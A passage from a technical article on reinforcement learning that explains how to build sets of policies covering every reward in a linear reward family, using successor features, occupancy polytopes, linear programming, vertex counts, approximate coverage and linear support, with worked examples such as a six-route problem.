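# Constructing policy sets that cover every reward in a linear reward family

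## What it means for a set of policies to cover a family of rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to act so that it collects as much as it can of a number called the reward. The reward is usually fixed before training, but sometimes the agent must be trained before the reward is known. This is manageable if the form of the reward is known in advance. The most studied form is a weighted sum of a few measurable features, such as kilos of ore or minutes of delay, with the weights left open. A single trained behaviour, or policy, will rarely suit every choice of weights, so training has to produce several. The question is how many policies are needed, and which ones, so that for any weights at least one of them is the best possible or close enough to it.

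There are practical reasons to compute a set of policies in advance. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a public transport system whose operator wants little delay and little pollution and can express both in money. The price of pollution credits changes every day, and a complex system may take too long to replan overnight. The operator can instead compute, once and with plenty of computing time, a set of plans that contains an optimal one for any price, then look up the right plan each morning. In other cases, plans need approval before they can be used. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes a disaster rescue team that learns the layout of the affected area shortly before it sets out and cannot validate, approve and rehearse a separate protocol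 for every possible layout.

Training from scratch is also slow, typically taking thousands or millions of interactions to learn one policy for one task (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025, *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*). Behavioural foundation models are also meant to avoid this. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes them as agents that train on data without rewards and then, once given a reward, produce an approximately optimal policy with no further learning.

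### Processes, policies and feature totals

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward. Without the reward, it is called a Markov control process, which describes how the environment responds to the agent but doesn't specify the agent's goal. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a distribution over actions, in each state.

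Discounting multiplies a reward received t steps from now by γᵗ, so early rewards count for more than late ones. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on each of the first three steps totals 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and a reward of 1 on every step forever totals 1/(1 − γ) = 10. A policy's occupancy measure applies the same weights to time. For each state and action, it gives the sum over all steps t of γᵗ times the probability that the agent is in that state and takes that action at step t. The occupancy measures of all policies form a flat-sided shape called the occupancy polytope.

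Each step also has a vector φ of d known features. A weight vector w, also d numbers, defines one reward, w·φ = w₁φ₁ + … + w_dφ_d, and the linear reward family is the set of all rewards obtained by varying w. Each reward in the family is also called a task. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) suggests that a weight can be read as a preference for its feature.

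The features determine which rewards can be written as weighted sums. If each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the family contains every reward that depends only on the state, and d equals the number of states. With fewer features, the family leaves out some of these rewards. Behavioural foundation models learn their features from data. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) cites a guarantee that the policy such a model retrieves is optimal if the reward lies in the span of the learned features.

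A policy's successor features, ψ, are the vector of expected discounted totals of each feature under that policy. The term comes from *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The idea extends Dayan's successor representation (1993), which tracks future states instead of future features. *Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) gives the example of a small maze where γ is 0.75 and the features of each square are the red, green and blue parts of its colour. An agent that spends most of its time in the greenish left half has totals of roughly (0.5, 3, 0.5), and one that stays near the bottom right corner has roughly (2, 1, 1). Both triples sum to 4, which is the discounted total of receiving 1 at every step.

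Why these totals are all one needs takes two lines, in which φₜ is the feature vector at step t and E the average over chance events:

value of the policy for w = E[w·φ₀ + γ w·φ₁ + γ² w·φ₂ + …]

= w·E[φ₀ + γ φ₁ + γ² φ₂ + …] = w·ψ

The second line follows because w is the same at every step and expectation is linear. So any policy, however complex, reduces to a single point in d-dimensional space, and computing its value for a new reward takes d multiplications and a sum. Some papers, including *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward* (Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), multiply ψ by 1 − γ to keep its entries between 0 and 1, which doesn't change how policies compare. With one feature per state, this scaled ψ is the occupancy measure normalized to a probability distribution over states.

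Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning had arrived at the same object from a different starting point. They give the agent a vector of rewards, one per objective, and call the vector of totals the multi-objective value. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, observed that if the features are the objectives, the successor features equal the multi-objective value, so methods and theorems about linear preferences from either literature apply in the other.

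### Six routes

An example with two features shows most of what can happen. The agent picks one of six routes at the start and makes no other decisions. The routes' feature totals, including any discounting, are A = (10, 0), B = (8, 5), C = (4, 8), D = (0, 9), E = (5, 5) and F = (0, 0).

If we plot each route's first total on the horizontal axis and its second on the vertical axis, F is at the origin, A is far to the right on the horizontal axis, D is high on the vertical axis, and B and C bulge outwards between A and D. The convex hull of the six points is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. Its corners are F, A, B, C and D, in that order, and E lies inside. We can find the best route for a weight vector w by sliding a line perpendicular to w across the hull in the direction of w. The last point the line touches is the optimum, and because the hull has straight sides,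 the last points touched always include a corner.

E therefore never has to be in the set. We can also check this by arithmetic. A lottery that picks B with probability 5/8, D with probability 5/24 and F with probability 1/6 has average totals of exactly (5, 5), the same as E. For every w, the value of E is then a weighted average of the values of B, D and F, so at least one of those three is as good as E. For the same reason, the set does not need any policy that randomises between routes, as long as the aim is to have an optimal policy for every w.

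An outcome on an edge of the hull, between two corners, can be optimal for some weights without being needed for coverage. In *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, Yang (2026) studies a planner who must reserve a small menu of first actions before the weights arrive and may plan freely afterwards. In one example, the hull has corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), and one action also leads to (1, 2), on the top edge. That outcome ties for best when the first weight is zero and the second is positive, but it is never the only best outcome. Yang proves that a menu loses nothing, over all weights between −1 and 1, exactly when its continuations reach every corner of the hull.

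Roijers and colleagues handle ties by distinguishing two sets. The undominated set contains every policy that is optimal for some allowed weight vector. For linear rewards they call this set the convex hull, in a narrower sense than the geometric one, since a corner like F can be optimal only for weights they exclude. A convex coverage set is any subset of the undominated set that still contains an optimal policy for every allowed weight vector, so it may leave out a policy like Yang's (1, 2). A problem can have several coverage sets, but the smallest is unique when treated as a set of ψ vectors.

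### Which weights count

Multiplying a reward by 3 triples every policy's value and leaves the ranking of the policies unchanged. Which policy is optimal therefore depends only on the direction of w, so authors restrict w to a bounded region.

In the multi-objective literature, the usual region is the weight simplex, where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. It suits problems like the mining example in the survey by Roijers and colleagues, where the features are kilos of different minerals and the weights are their market prices, which do not go below zero. Zahavy and colleagues use the weight ball, which is all weight vectors of length at most 1, because it contains every direction. In their grid world, the weights determine which kinds of object the agent should pick up and which it should avoid, so the region must include weights of both signs. Yang uses a box, with each weight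 between −1 and 1, which also contains every direction.

In their 2022 paper, Alegre and colleagues restrict weights to the simplex "without loss of generality", because optimal policies do not depend on the scale of the reward. But multiplying by a positive number cannot change the sign of a weight, so the simplex leaves out every direction with a negative entry, such as (1, −1). It keeps a quarter of all directions with two features and one in 1,024 with ten. To use a simplex method on signed weights, one can add a negated copy of each feature, so that a weight of −1 on minutes of delay becomes a weight of +1 on minus minutes of delay. This doubles the number of features. If the sign of every weight is known beforehand, one can instead flip the features whose weights are negative, which covers the same rewards without adding features.

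For the six routes, the answer depends on the choice of region. On the simplex, the weight w₁ on the first feature determines the other weight, 1 − w₁.

| Route | Feature totals | Best on the simplex when w₁ is | Other directions in which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 5/7 to 1 | first weight positive, second negative |
| B | (8, 5) | 3/7 to 5/7 | none |
| C | (4, 8) | 1/5 to 3/7 | none |
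| D | (0, 9) | 0 to 1/5 | first weight negative, second positive |
| E | (5, 5) | never | none |
| F | (0, 0) | never | both weights negative |

Four routes, A to D, cover the simplex. The weight vectors where the best route changes, here at w₁ = 1/5, 3/7 and 5/7, are called corner weights. The ball needs a fifth route, F, which collects neither feature and is best when both are harmful. A set trained only on the simplex has no such policy. At w = (−1, −1), scaled down to fit the ball, D is the least bad of the four routes but still collects 9 units of harmful features.

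### Four aims that look alike

So far, "cover" has meant that the set contains an optimal policy for every weight vector. Researchers also pursue three weaker or different goals, often described in similar terms, that can lead to different policy sets.

One relaxation is the ε-coverage set, which Alegre and colleagues define as a set whose best member is within ε of the optimal value for every allowed w. The scale of the weights matters here, although it did not for exact coverage. Dropping C from the six routes gives a largest loss of 2/3 on the simplex, about 0.89 on the ball and 1 in Yang's box. These losses occur at weight vectors that differ only in length, each weighting the second feature twice as heavily as the first. Yang gives the general rule for the box: the largest loss is the greatest distance from a corner of the full hull to the hull of the remaining outcomes, measured by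 summing the absolute differences in each feature. Comparing ε between papers therefore requires checking how each normalises its weights.

Zahavy and colleagues look for the set of policies with the best worst-case value. They assume the agent uses the set in the simplest way, called the set-max policy. Given w, the agent picks the stored policy with the highest w·ψ and follows it throughout. A set's worst-case value is the lowest value the set-max policy achieves for any w in the ball. The agent chooses its policy after the weights are known, so the maximum over policies goes inside the minimum over w.

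The remaining aim concerns regret, the optimal value for a reward minus the value the agent obtains on it. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) treats the choice of a single policy under an uncertain reward as a game in which the decision maker picks a policy and an adversary picks the reward that maximizes its regret. The best policy minimizes this maximum regret. Lutz and colleagues extend the criterion to k policies from which the agent may choose once the uncertainty resolves. Unlike the 2012 paper, they let the transition probabilities vary as well as the reward, but they allow only a finite list of possible environments.

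The six routes show how far apart the last two aims can be. All figures are for the simplex.

| Stored routes | Worst-case value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| E | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 4 |
| B, C | 6.29 | 2 |
| A, C | 5.71 | 1 |
| A, B, D | 6 | 0.67 |
| A, B, C, D | 6.29 | 0 |

If we can store two routes, B and C give the best worst-case value. They reach 6.29, the highest that any set can reach here, because the hardest weight vector has w₁ = 3/7, where B and C tie for best. A and C are the best pair for regret, since the better of the two is never more than 1 short of the optimum. If we can store only one route, B and E have the same worst-case value, even though E is never needed, but B has lower regret.

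The difference is extreme on the ball. F alone has a value of 0 for every w, and no set can guarantee more than 0, because the optimal value is 0 when both weights are negative. By the worst-case criterion, F alone is therefore as good as all six routes together, even though it collects nothing and its regret at w = (1, 0) is 10.

Alegre and colleagues saw something similar in 2022 in Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine on a grid trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. They compared their own method with the worst-case method of Zahavy and colleagues and with training on random weights, averaging the results over 64 weight vectors from the simplex. The worst-case method learned no new policies after it had solved the task with the lowest optimal value, while the other two kept improving. It worked as designed, but it was designed to improve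 worst-case performance, and the comparison measured average performance.

Exact coverage, ε-coverage and minimax regret all depend on a set's largest regret. A coverage set has a largest regret of 0, and an ε-coverage set has a largest regret of at most ε. Minimax regret with k policies is the smallest ε that a set of k policies can achieve. In the example, a single policy is enough to maximize the worst-case value. A policy that chooses B with probability 4/7 and C with probability 3/7 has totals of 6.29 in both features, so its value is 6.29 for every w on the simplex. A set of policies improves performance on all the weights except the worst ones, but the worst-case value does not measure that improvement.

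Some evidence suggests that a few policies can remove most of the regret. In the benchmarks of Lutz and colleagues, regret always fell most when a second policy was added, often to nearly zero. The routes behave similarly, with a smallest possible regret of 4 for one route, 1 for two and 0.67 for three. Finding the best small set can still be hard. Lutz and colleagues prove that their problem is NP-hard even for k = 1, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) cites an earlier proof by Xu and Mannor that computing a single minimax-regret policy is also NP-hard when only the reward is uncertain.

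### One start or every state

When the reward is fixed and known, a single policy is optimal from every state, so the start hardly matters. The distinction remains in the definitions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning under uncertain dynamics, calls a policy optimal if it is best from a given start distribution and uniformly optimal if it is best from all of them. A policy that is only optimal may act badly in states it never reaches from that start. For example, if route E contained a fork, the policies for A to D would cover the simplex from the start whatever they did at the fork, because none of them reaches it.

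With a family of rewards, the start distribution also affects how many policies are needed. Suppose the agent begins half the time at a second place, from which it can take one of two routes with totals (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first route is better when w₁ is above 1/2 and the second when it is below. Because 1/2 lies in the middle of the range in which B is best from the original start, a coverage set now needs two versions of the policy that takes B, one for each route, and its size goes from four to five. Roijers and colleagues warn that whether a policy belongs in a coverage set can depend on the start distribution, so one has to specify that distribution with care.

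For each state, Brantley and colleagues keep the whole set of feature totals the agent can achieve from there, and their pictures of a nine-square grid show that the set's shape differs between squares. In Yang's problem, a planner who must reserve a menu in every state has a separate covering requirement for each state, whereas one who cares only about the first state can prune most of what lies downstream. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) has the strongest requirement. It studies how much data an agent needs when preferences arrive only after data collection ends, and it guarantees a near-optimal policy for all preferences and all initial states simultaneously.

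Most methods for building policy sets provide coverage only for a fixed start distribution, and Zahavy et al. and Alegre et al. both define ψ as an average over such a distribution. This is enough for the set-max policy, which chooses a stored policy once, at the start. It is less clear that it is enough for generalized policy improvement (GPI). In each state, GPI takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy, so the result depends on how the stored policies behave in states they might never have visited.

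## Linear programming and the number of policies needed (from 1960)

Linear programming gives an exact description of everything an agent could do in its environment, which we need in order to count the policies a reward family requires. A linear program maximizes a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. From 1960 onwards, Alan Manne, F. d'Epenoux and Cyrus Derman worked out how to write a Markov decision process in this form, and Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes* (1994) presents the result as a standard method.

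The variables are the entries of the occupancy measure: x(s, a) is the discounted time the agent spends in state s taking action a. For a known reward r, the program is

maximize Σ r(s, a) x(s, a), summed over all states and actions,

subject to Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s,

and x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s, and the sum on the right runs over all s′ and a′. These flow constraints require the total discounted time spent in s, on the left, to equal the discounted time that flows into s, on the right. That time comes either from the start or from states one step earlier, and the second part is multiplied by γ because of the one-step delay. Adding the equations for all states gives T = 1 + γT for the total discounted time T, so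 T = 1/(1 − γ).

In a small example, the agent starts in a state where it can stay or go, and going takes it to a second state that it never leaves. With γ = 0.9, the two flow constraints reduce to 0.1·x(stay) + x(go) = 1 and x(second state) = 9·x(go). The solutions form a line segment. At one end the agent always stays, and the times (x(stay), x(go), x(second state)) are (10, 0, 0). At the other end it leaves at once, and they are (0, 1, 9).

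The reward appears only in the sum to be maximized. The constraints depend on the environment alone, so they stay the same for every reward in the linear family.

### Why the solutions are exactly the occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of any policy satisfies the constraints, since the agent can only be in a state by starting there or transitioning into it. Conversely, any solution x is the occupancy measure of some policy. In *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Objectives*, Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger (2006) construct this policy by choosing action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total time in s. If the total time in s is zero, the policy can choose any action there.

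This policy's occupancy measure is x. Once the policy is fixed, the constraints become one equation per state for the total time in that state, and both x and the policy's true occupancy measure solve them. These equations have only one solution. If there were two, their difference D would satisfy D = γPD, where P moves time between states without adding any. The sum of the absolute values of D would then be at most γ times itself, which is possible only if D is zero.

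In the example, the midpoint of the segment is (5, 0.5, 4.5), so the policy that produces it stays with probability 5/5.5, or 10/11. A policy that stays with probability 1/2 at each step soon leaves, so it produces about (0.91, 0.91, 8.18), which is much closer to the endpoint for leaving immediately.

Chatterjee and colleagues use the same construction to show that memory is of no use here. If we take a policy that bases its choices on the whole history, compute its discounted times and take the same ratios, we get a policy that looks only at the current state. The two policies have the same occupancy measure, so they have the same value for every reward.

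### Corners and deterministic policies

The feasible set is a polytope, so the argument that ruled out route E applies to a whole environment. The value of any policy is a weighted average of the values at the vertices, so every reward has an optimum at a vertex.

The vertices are the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. This is because the program has one equation per state, and a vertex has at most as many non-zero variables as equations. If the agent reaches every state, each state needs at least one non-zero variable, so each has exactly one, and the policy takes only the corresponding action there.

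*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the vertices of the set of occupancy measures are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, without requiring the agent to reach every state. If a deterministic policy's occupancy measure were a mixture of two others, neither of the two could include any time spent on an action that the policy never takes. Both would then match the policy's actions in every state they cover, so all three measures would be the same. The policy's measure is therefore a vertex. Conversely, each vertex is the only optimum for some reward. Every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so the vertex must be that policy's occupancy measure.

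The correspondence does not depend on discounting. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves it for the average cost per step, assuming that each policy settles into a single long-run distribution over states.

With |S| states and |A| actions in each, there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies, so a coverage set never needs more than that many. Twenty states with four actions each already allow about 10¹² policies. Some policies share a vertex because they have the same occupancy measure. For example, if an agent first chooses between two rooms and then between two actions in the room it enters, its three binary choices give eight deterministic policies but only four different occupancy measures, because the choice in the unvisited room has no effect. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*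 (2025) shows that, for problems with a fixed number of steps, the number of vertices equals the number of deterministic policies in the regular case and can be smaller when policies leave some states unvisited.

### From occupancy measures to features

Much larger savings come from the features. A policy's successor features are a weighted sum of its occupancy measure,

ψ = Σ x(s, a) φ(s, a), summed over all states and actions,

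so the set of all achievable ψ is the occupancy polytope projected linearly onto d dimensions. It is again a polytope. Each of its vertices is the projection of at least one vertex of the original, but most of the original's vertices can end up in the interior, or on top of one another.

Even when the reward can be any function of the state, the projection loses some vertices. With one feature per state, it adds up the time spent on different actions in each state. Suppose one action leads left, another leads right, and a third tosses a coin between the two. The policy that always takes the third action is deterministic, but the time it spends in each state is an average of the times that result from the other two actions, so no state-based reward requires it. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that searching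 among all deterministic policies can be wasteful for such rewards. They call the task of finding the smallest set with a policy at every vertex of this state polytope the vertex discovery problem.

With fewer features, the difference can be very large. In an example by Yang, a single first action leads at random to one of m states, and in each the agent chooses between a feature value of 0 and 1. The probabilities of the states are proportional to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so every combination of choices has a different expected total. With m = 10, the 1,024 deterministic policies have 1,024 different totals, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Yet two policies are enough, because whatever the weight on this one feature, either always choosing 1 or always choosing 0 is optimal.

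For weights in the ball or the box, the smallest coverage set has exactly as many policies as the projected polytope has vertices. Yang proves this by noting that for every vertex u, there is a weight vector w for which u is better than all other points of the polytope. A policy is optimal for w only if its ψ equals u, so the set must contain a policy with that ψ. Each policy has only one ψ, even if it is randomized, so every vertex needs its own policy. One deterministic policy per vertex is also enough. On the simplex, the same argument applies to the vertices that are the only optimum for some non-negative weights, which is why four of the five corners were enough for the six routes.

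The proof also gives a way to test whether a set of policies covers the family. For each vertex, we choose a weight vector for which that vertex is the only optimum. The set covers the family exactly when it contains an optimal policy for each of these weights, so a polytope with v vertices needs at most v tests. The right weights depend on the polytope. Yang gives an example with three outcomes, (0, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 2), and a set that contains only the first two. One of the two stored outcomes is optimal at every corner of the weight box, where each weight is 1 or −1. But at w = (1, 0), the missing outcome has value 1 and the stored ones have value 0.

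The nine-square grid of Brantley and colleagues, which has two features, shows how large the saving is in an ordinary small environment. If the agent has the usual four moves in each square, there are 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic policies, but the set of feature totals achievable from the top left square has only five corners.

### Counting the corners

The number of corners depends on how the choices in an environment affect the features. At one extreme is a chain of d steps in which step k gives either +1 or −1 unit of feature k. Up to discounting, which only rescales each feature, the possible totals are all vectors with entries ±1, which are the corners of a d-dimensional cube. Each corner is the only optimum for the weight vector with the same signs, so covering the ball takes all 2^d policies, which is 1,024 for ten features and over a million for twenty. This equals the upper bound of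 |A|^|S|, since the chain has d states with two actions each.

This count applies to the set-max policy. GPI, which chooses among the policies again in every state, can need far fewer. The count also depends on allowing negative weights, because on the simplex the single policy that always takes +1 is optimal for every weight vector.

Environments usually have many more decisions than features. Take a chain of n steps where step k offers a choice between two feature vectors, a_k and b_k, and the choice does not affect later steps. For a weight vector w, the agent should take b_k if w·(b_k − a_k) is positive and a_k if it is negative. As w varies, the choice at step k changes only when w crosses the plane where w·(b_k − a_k) = 0. The n planes pass through the origin and cut the space of weights into regions. Each region has its own optimal policy, so the number of policies needed is the number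 of regions.

With two features, the planes are lines through the origin, and n different lines make 2n regions. With three features, we can add the planes one at a time. The first makes 2 regions. When the nth plane arrives, the earlier n − 1 planes cross it in at most n − 1 lines through the origin, which divide it into at most 2(n − 1) sectors, and every sector splits one old region in two. For n = 10 the total is 2 + 2 + 4 + 6 + … + 18 = 92. The same argument in d dimensions gives at most

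2 · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. The set of feature totals in this example is a zonotope, the shape formed by adding up line segments, and this formula is the standard limit on its number of vertices.

| Binary steps | Deterministic policies | Needed with 2 features | With 3 features | With 5 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
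| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 92 | 512 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 382 | 10,072 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 100 | 2,452 | 463,052 |

For a fixed number of features d, the count grows like n^(d−1), which is polynomial in the chain length n. When d = n, the count is 2ⁿ, as in the cube example.

### Two features can already be too many

In most environments, an action also changes which choices come next. The number of policies needed then does not stay polynomial, even for a fixed number of features. Researchers studying shortest paths established this decades before anyone trained policy sets.

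In their problem, every edge e of a directed acyclic graph has cost a_e λ + b_e, where λ is a parameter, and the task is to find the lowest-cost path between two given vertices for every λ. The cost of a path is also linear in λ. This is a Markov decision process with two features, the sums of the a_e and the b_e along the path. The weights are proportional to (−λ, −1) because the reward is the negative of the cost. The paths needed to cover all values of λ are therefore the policies needed to cover half of all weight directions.

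Gajjar and Radhakrishnan (2018) give the history and the exact bounds in *Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs*. Carstensen showed in 1983 that some graphs with n vertices need n^Ω(log n) paths, meaning n raised to at least a constant times log n. She also presented a matching upper bound, which she credited to Gusfield, of n^(log n + O(1)) paths for any graph with n vertices. The worst-case number of paths therefore eventually exceeds every fixed power of n but stays far below 2ⁿ.

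The upper bound can be explained with polygons. Suppose the graph consists of layers of n vertices and we cut it at the middle layer. Each path through a given middle vertex joins a first half to a second half, so the set of feature totals for these paths is the sum of the sets for the two halves. Every edge of the sum's convex hull is parallel to an edge of one of the two halves' hulls, so the sum's hull has at most as many corners as the other two together. There are n middle vertices, so doubling the number of layers multiplies the number of corners by at most 2n. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan give the resulting bound as ½(2n)^k for 2^k − 1 layers. A graph with 15 layers of 10 vertices has up to 10¹⁵ paths, of which at most 80,000 are needed.

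With three features, adding the corner counts no longer gives a bound, because the sum of two three-dimensional polytopes can have many more corners than the two have together. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan still prove a bound of n^((log n)² + O(log n)) for three features, but say that their method does not work for more.

Restricting the weights to the simplex doesn't remove the problem. The path changes only within some finite range of λ, say [−L, L]. Suppose we replace the two features of each edge with b_e − L·a_e and b_e + L·a_e. Weights of 1 − t and t on these new features then give the same cost as λ = (2t − 1)L, so every λ in the range corresponds to a point on the simplex.

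Nikolova conjectured in 2009 that planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges and resemble road networks, need only polynomially many paths, but Gajjar and Radhakrishnan refuted this with planar graphs that need n^Ω(log n) paths. The constructions use edge weights with up to about (log n)³ binary digits, so the largest weights grow faster than any polynomial in n. Yang notes that if each step adds at most one unit of one feature and nothing is random, H steps can produce at most (H + 1)^d different totals, which is polynomial for fixed d. According to work by Correa and colleagues that Gajjar and Radhakrishnan cite, graphs built only by joining pieces in series or in parallel need a number of paths proportional to n.

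Linear programs in general can require even more solutions. *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (Nemesch, Ruzika and colleagues, 2025) describes a construction by Murty with N variables and one parameter that needs 2^(N/2) solutions. Murty's program is not a Markov decision process, so it does not establish the largest number of policies that two features can require when transitions are random.

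### Sets that are nearly optimal

Many of these corners must lie very close together, and dropping some of them loses little value. We can work out how many policies an ε-coverage set needs using the fact that a policy's value cannot change quickly with w.

Suppose no policy's ψ is longer than L. If each step's feature vector has length at most 1, we can take L = 1/(1 − γ). Let π′ be optimal for w′, with successor features ψ′, and let ψ* belong to an optimal policy for a nearby w. The regret of π′ at w is

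w·(ψ* − ψ′) = w′·(ψ* − ψ′) + (w − w′)·(ψ* − ψ′).

The first term on the right is at most zero, because π′ is optimal for w′. The second is at most 2L times the distance between w and w′. So if we train one policy for each point of a grid, and every allowed w lies within ε/(2L) of a grid point, these policies form an ε-coverage set. If training falls short of the optimum by η at each grid point, the regret is at most ε + η.

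A unit ball in d dimensions needs at most (1 + 4L/ε)^d such points. This bound does not include the number of states or actions, but it grows exponentially with d and depends on the horizon through L. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible value), the bound is 41^d, or 68,921 policies for three features and about 116 million for five.

The grid bound is much larger than necessary. Regret is proportional to the length of w, so only its direction matters, and for two features 63 evenly spaced directions give the same guarantee. The bound also allows neighbouring grid points to have completely different policies. If the achievable totals filled a disc of radius 10, seven evenly spaced policies would have a regret below 1. Round shapes need the most policies when ε is small, because they have no corners, and the number needed grows like (L/ε)^((d−1)/2). This exponent is about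 half that of the grid bound, but it still rises with the number of features.

The six routes have few corners, so most training runs on a grid of weights are redundant. On the simplex, the nearest-point argument needs ten weights to guarantee a regret of at most 1, for example w₁ = 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Training on these ten weights returns only four different routes, and routes A and C alone give the same guarantee.

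### Approximate trade-off curves

Research on optimization with several objectives offers a related count, with relative instead of absolute errors. The Pareto curve is the set of outcomes that no other outcome beats in one objective without being worse in another. Because this curve can be exponentially large or even infinite, *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources* (Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 2000) studies ε-approximate curves. For every possible outcome, such a curve contains one that is at least as good in every objective, up to a factor of 1 + ε.

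They prove that such a set always exists with a size polynomial in the problem size and 1/ε, although exponential in the number of objectives. They divide the space of outcomes into boxes whose sides span a factor of 1 + ε and keep one outcome from each occupied box. The number of boxes depends on the logarithm of the range of values. An objective that runs from 1 to a million needs 145 intervals for ε = 0.1, and doubling the range adds only seven or eight more. With two objectives, it is enough to keep the outcome with the highest second objective in each interval of the first, which gives at most 145 outcomes instead of 145².

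This result shows that the set exists, but finding it can be a separate difficulty. For linear objectives over a convex set, which includes the occupancy polytope, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis show that one can build the approximate curve in polynomial time exactly when one can optimize a single objective in polynomial time. One of their two algorithms again uses a grid over the weights. It solves the single-objective problem for all whole-number weights from 0 to M, with M = 4k²/ε for k objectives, then continues with larger weights in increasing steps to handle objectives of very different sizes. For two objectives and ε = 0.1, the first stage alone uses 161² = 25,921 weight vectors, so their description of the algorithm as slower but polynomial seems fair.

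The solutions it returns approximate the curve if we can mix them, but mixing is unnecessary when the reward is linear. If a mixture comes within a factor of 1 + ε of some outcome in every objective, it also does so for every non-negative weighting of the objectives. For each weighting, the best policy in the mixture is at least as good as the mixture itself.

Chatterjee and colleagues extended these results to Markov decision processes by giving the linear program several objectives. For a fixed number of objectives, the size of a discounted process's approximate Pareto curve and the time needed to compute it are therefore polynomial in the size of the process and in 1/ε. Carstensen's graphs with nonnegative costs also have approximate curves of polynomial size, although covering them exactly with two features takes more than polynomially many policies.

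Approximating a Pareto curve, however, can take more policies than covering every linear reward. In an example by Chatterjee and colleagues, the agent chooses once between an action that earns only the first reward and one that earns only the second. For any linear combination of the rewards, one of the two deterministic policies is optimal. A policy that randomizes between them is also Pareto-optimal, and no deterministic policy achieves its totals. An ε-approximate Pareto curve must come close to every point on the segment between the two policies' totals in both rewards at once, which takes ten policies when ε is 0.1 and a hundred when it is 0.01. Deciding whether some policy achieves at least a given vector of totals takes polynomial time, but the problem is NP-complete for deterministic policies that use only the current state.

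Diakonikolas and Yannakakis, in *Succinct approximate convex Pareto curves*, therefore proposed a weaker requirement, that mixtures of the stored solutions come close, and observed that it can allow sets smaller by an arbitrarily large factor. This is the requirement that fits a linear reward family with non-negative weights. Relative errors make little sense on the weight ball, where the optimal value can be zero or negative, so the absolute ε of the grid bound is the more natural measure there.

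Small sets exist, but an algorithm may not find the smallest. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm can usually access the environment only through a training procedure that takes a weight vector and returns a policy. Nemesch and colleagues report a result by Helfrich and colleagues for this kind of access, in optimization problems with non-negative costs. Even if the procedure always returns an optimal solution, no algorithm that relies on it alone can guarantee a set smaller than d times the minimum size, where d is the number of objectives. For two objectives, an algorithm by Bazgan and colleagues achieves the factor of 2. If the procedure is only approximately optimal, as training usually is, no such algorithm can guarantee a constant factor for four objectives.

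The choice of weights still matters in practice. Nemesch and colleagues describe tests on generated knapsack and travelling-salesman problems in which a method that chose each new weight vector based on the solutions found so far outperformed the other general approximation algorithms, including those that work through a fixed grid.

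## Computing the complete set exactly (1988 to 2016)

Choosing each new weight vector based on the policies already found can save training runs and, with the right choice of weights, also let us know when the set is complete. Cheng's 1988 doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for partially observable Markov decision processes*, introduced a method of this kind, called linear support, for agents that cannot observe which state they are in.

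Such an agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state. A fixed plan's value is the average of its values in each state, weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief, just as a policy's value w·ψ is linear in w. The probabilities in a belief are non-negative and sum to 1, so the possible beliefs form a simplex with one corner per state.

Barrett and Narayanan (2008) point out in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* that the translation also works in the other direction. Suppose only one of the d features earns reward, the agent never finds out which, and wᵢ is the probability that it is feature i. The expected reward at each step is then w·φ, and the probabilities never change. Finding a coverage set for a linear reward family is thus a special case of planning without seeing the full state.

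### Corner weights

Let V_S(w) be the highest value of any stored policy for w, and V*(w) the highest value of any policy. Both are maxima of linear functions, so both are convex and piecewise linear. The difference V*(w) − V_S(w) is the regret of the set-max policy at w, also called the set's shortfall.

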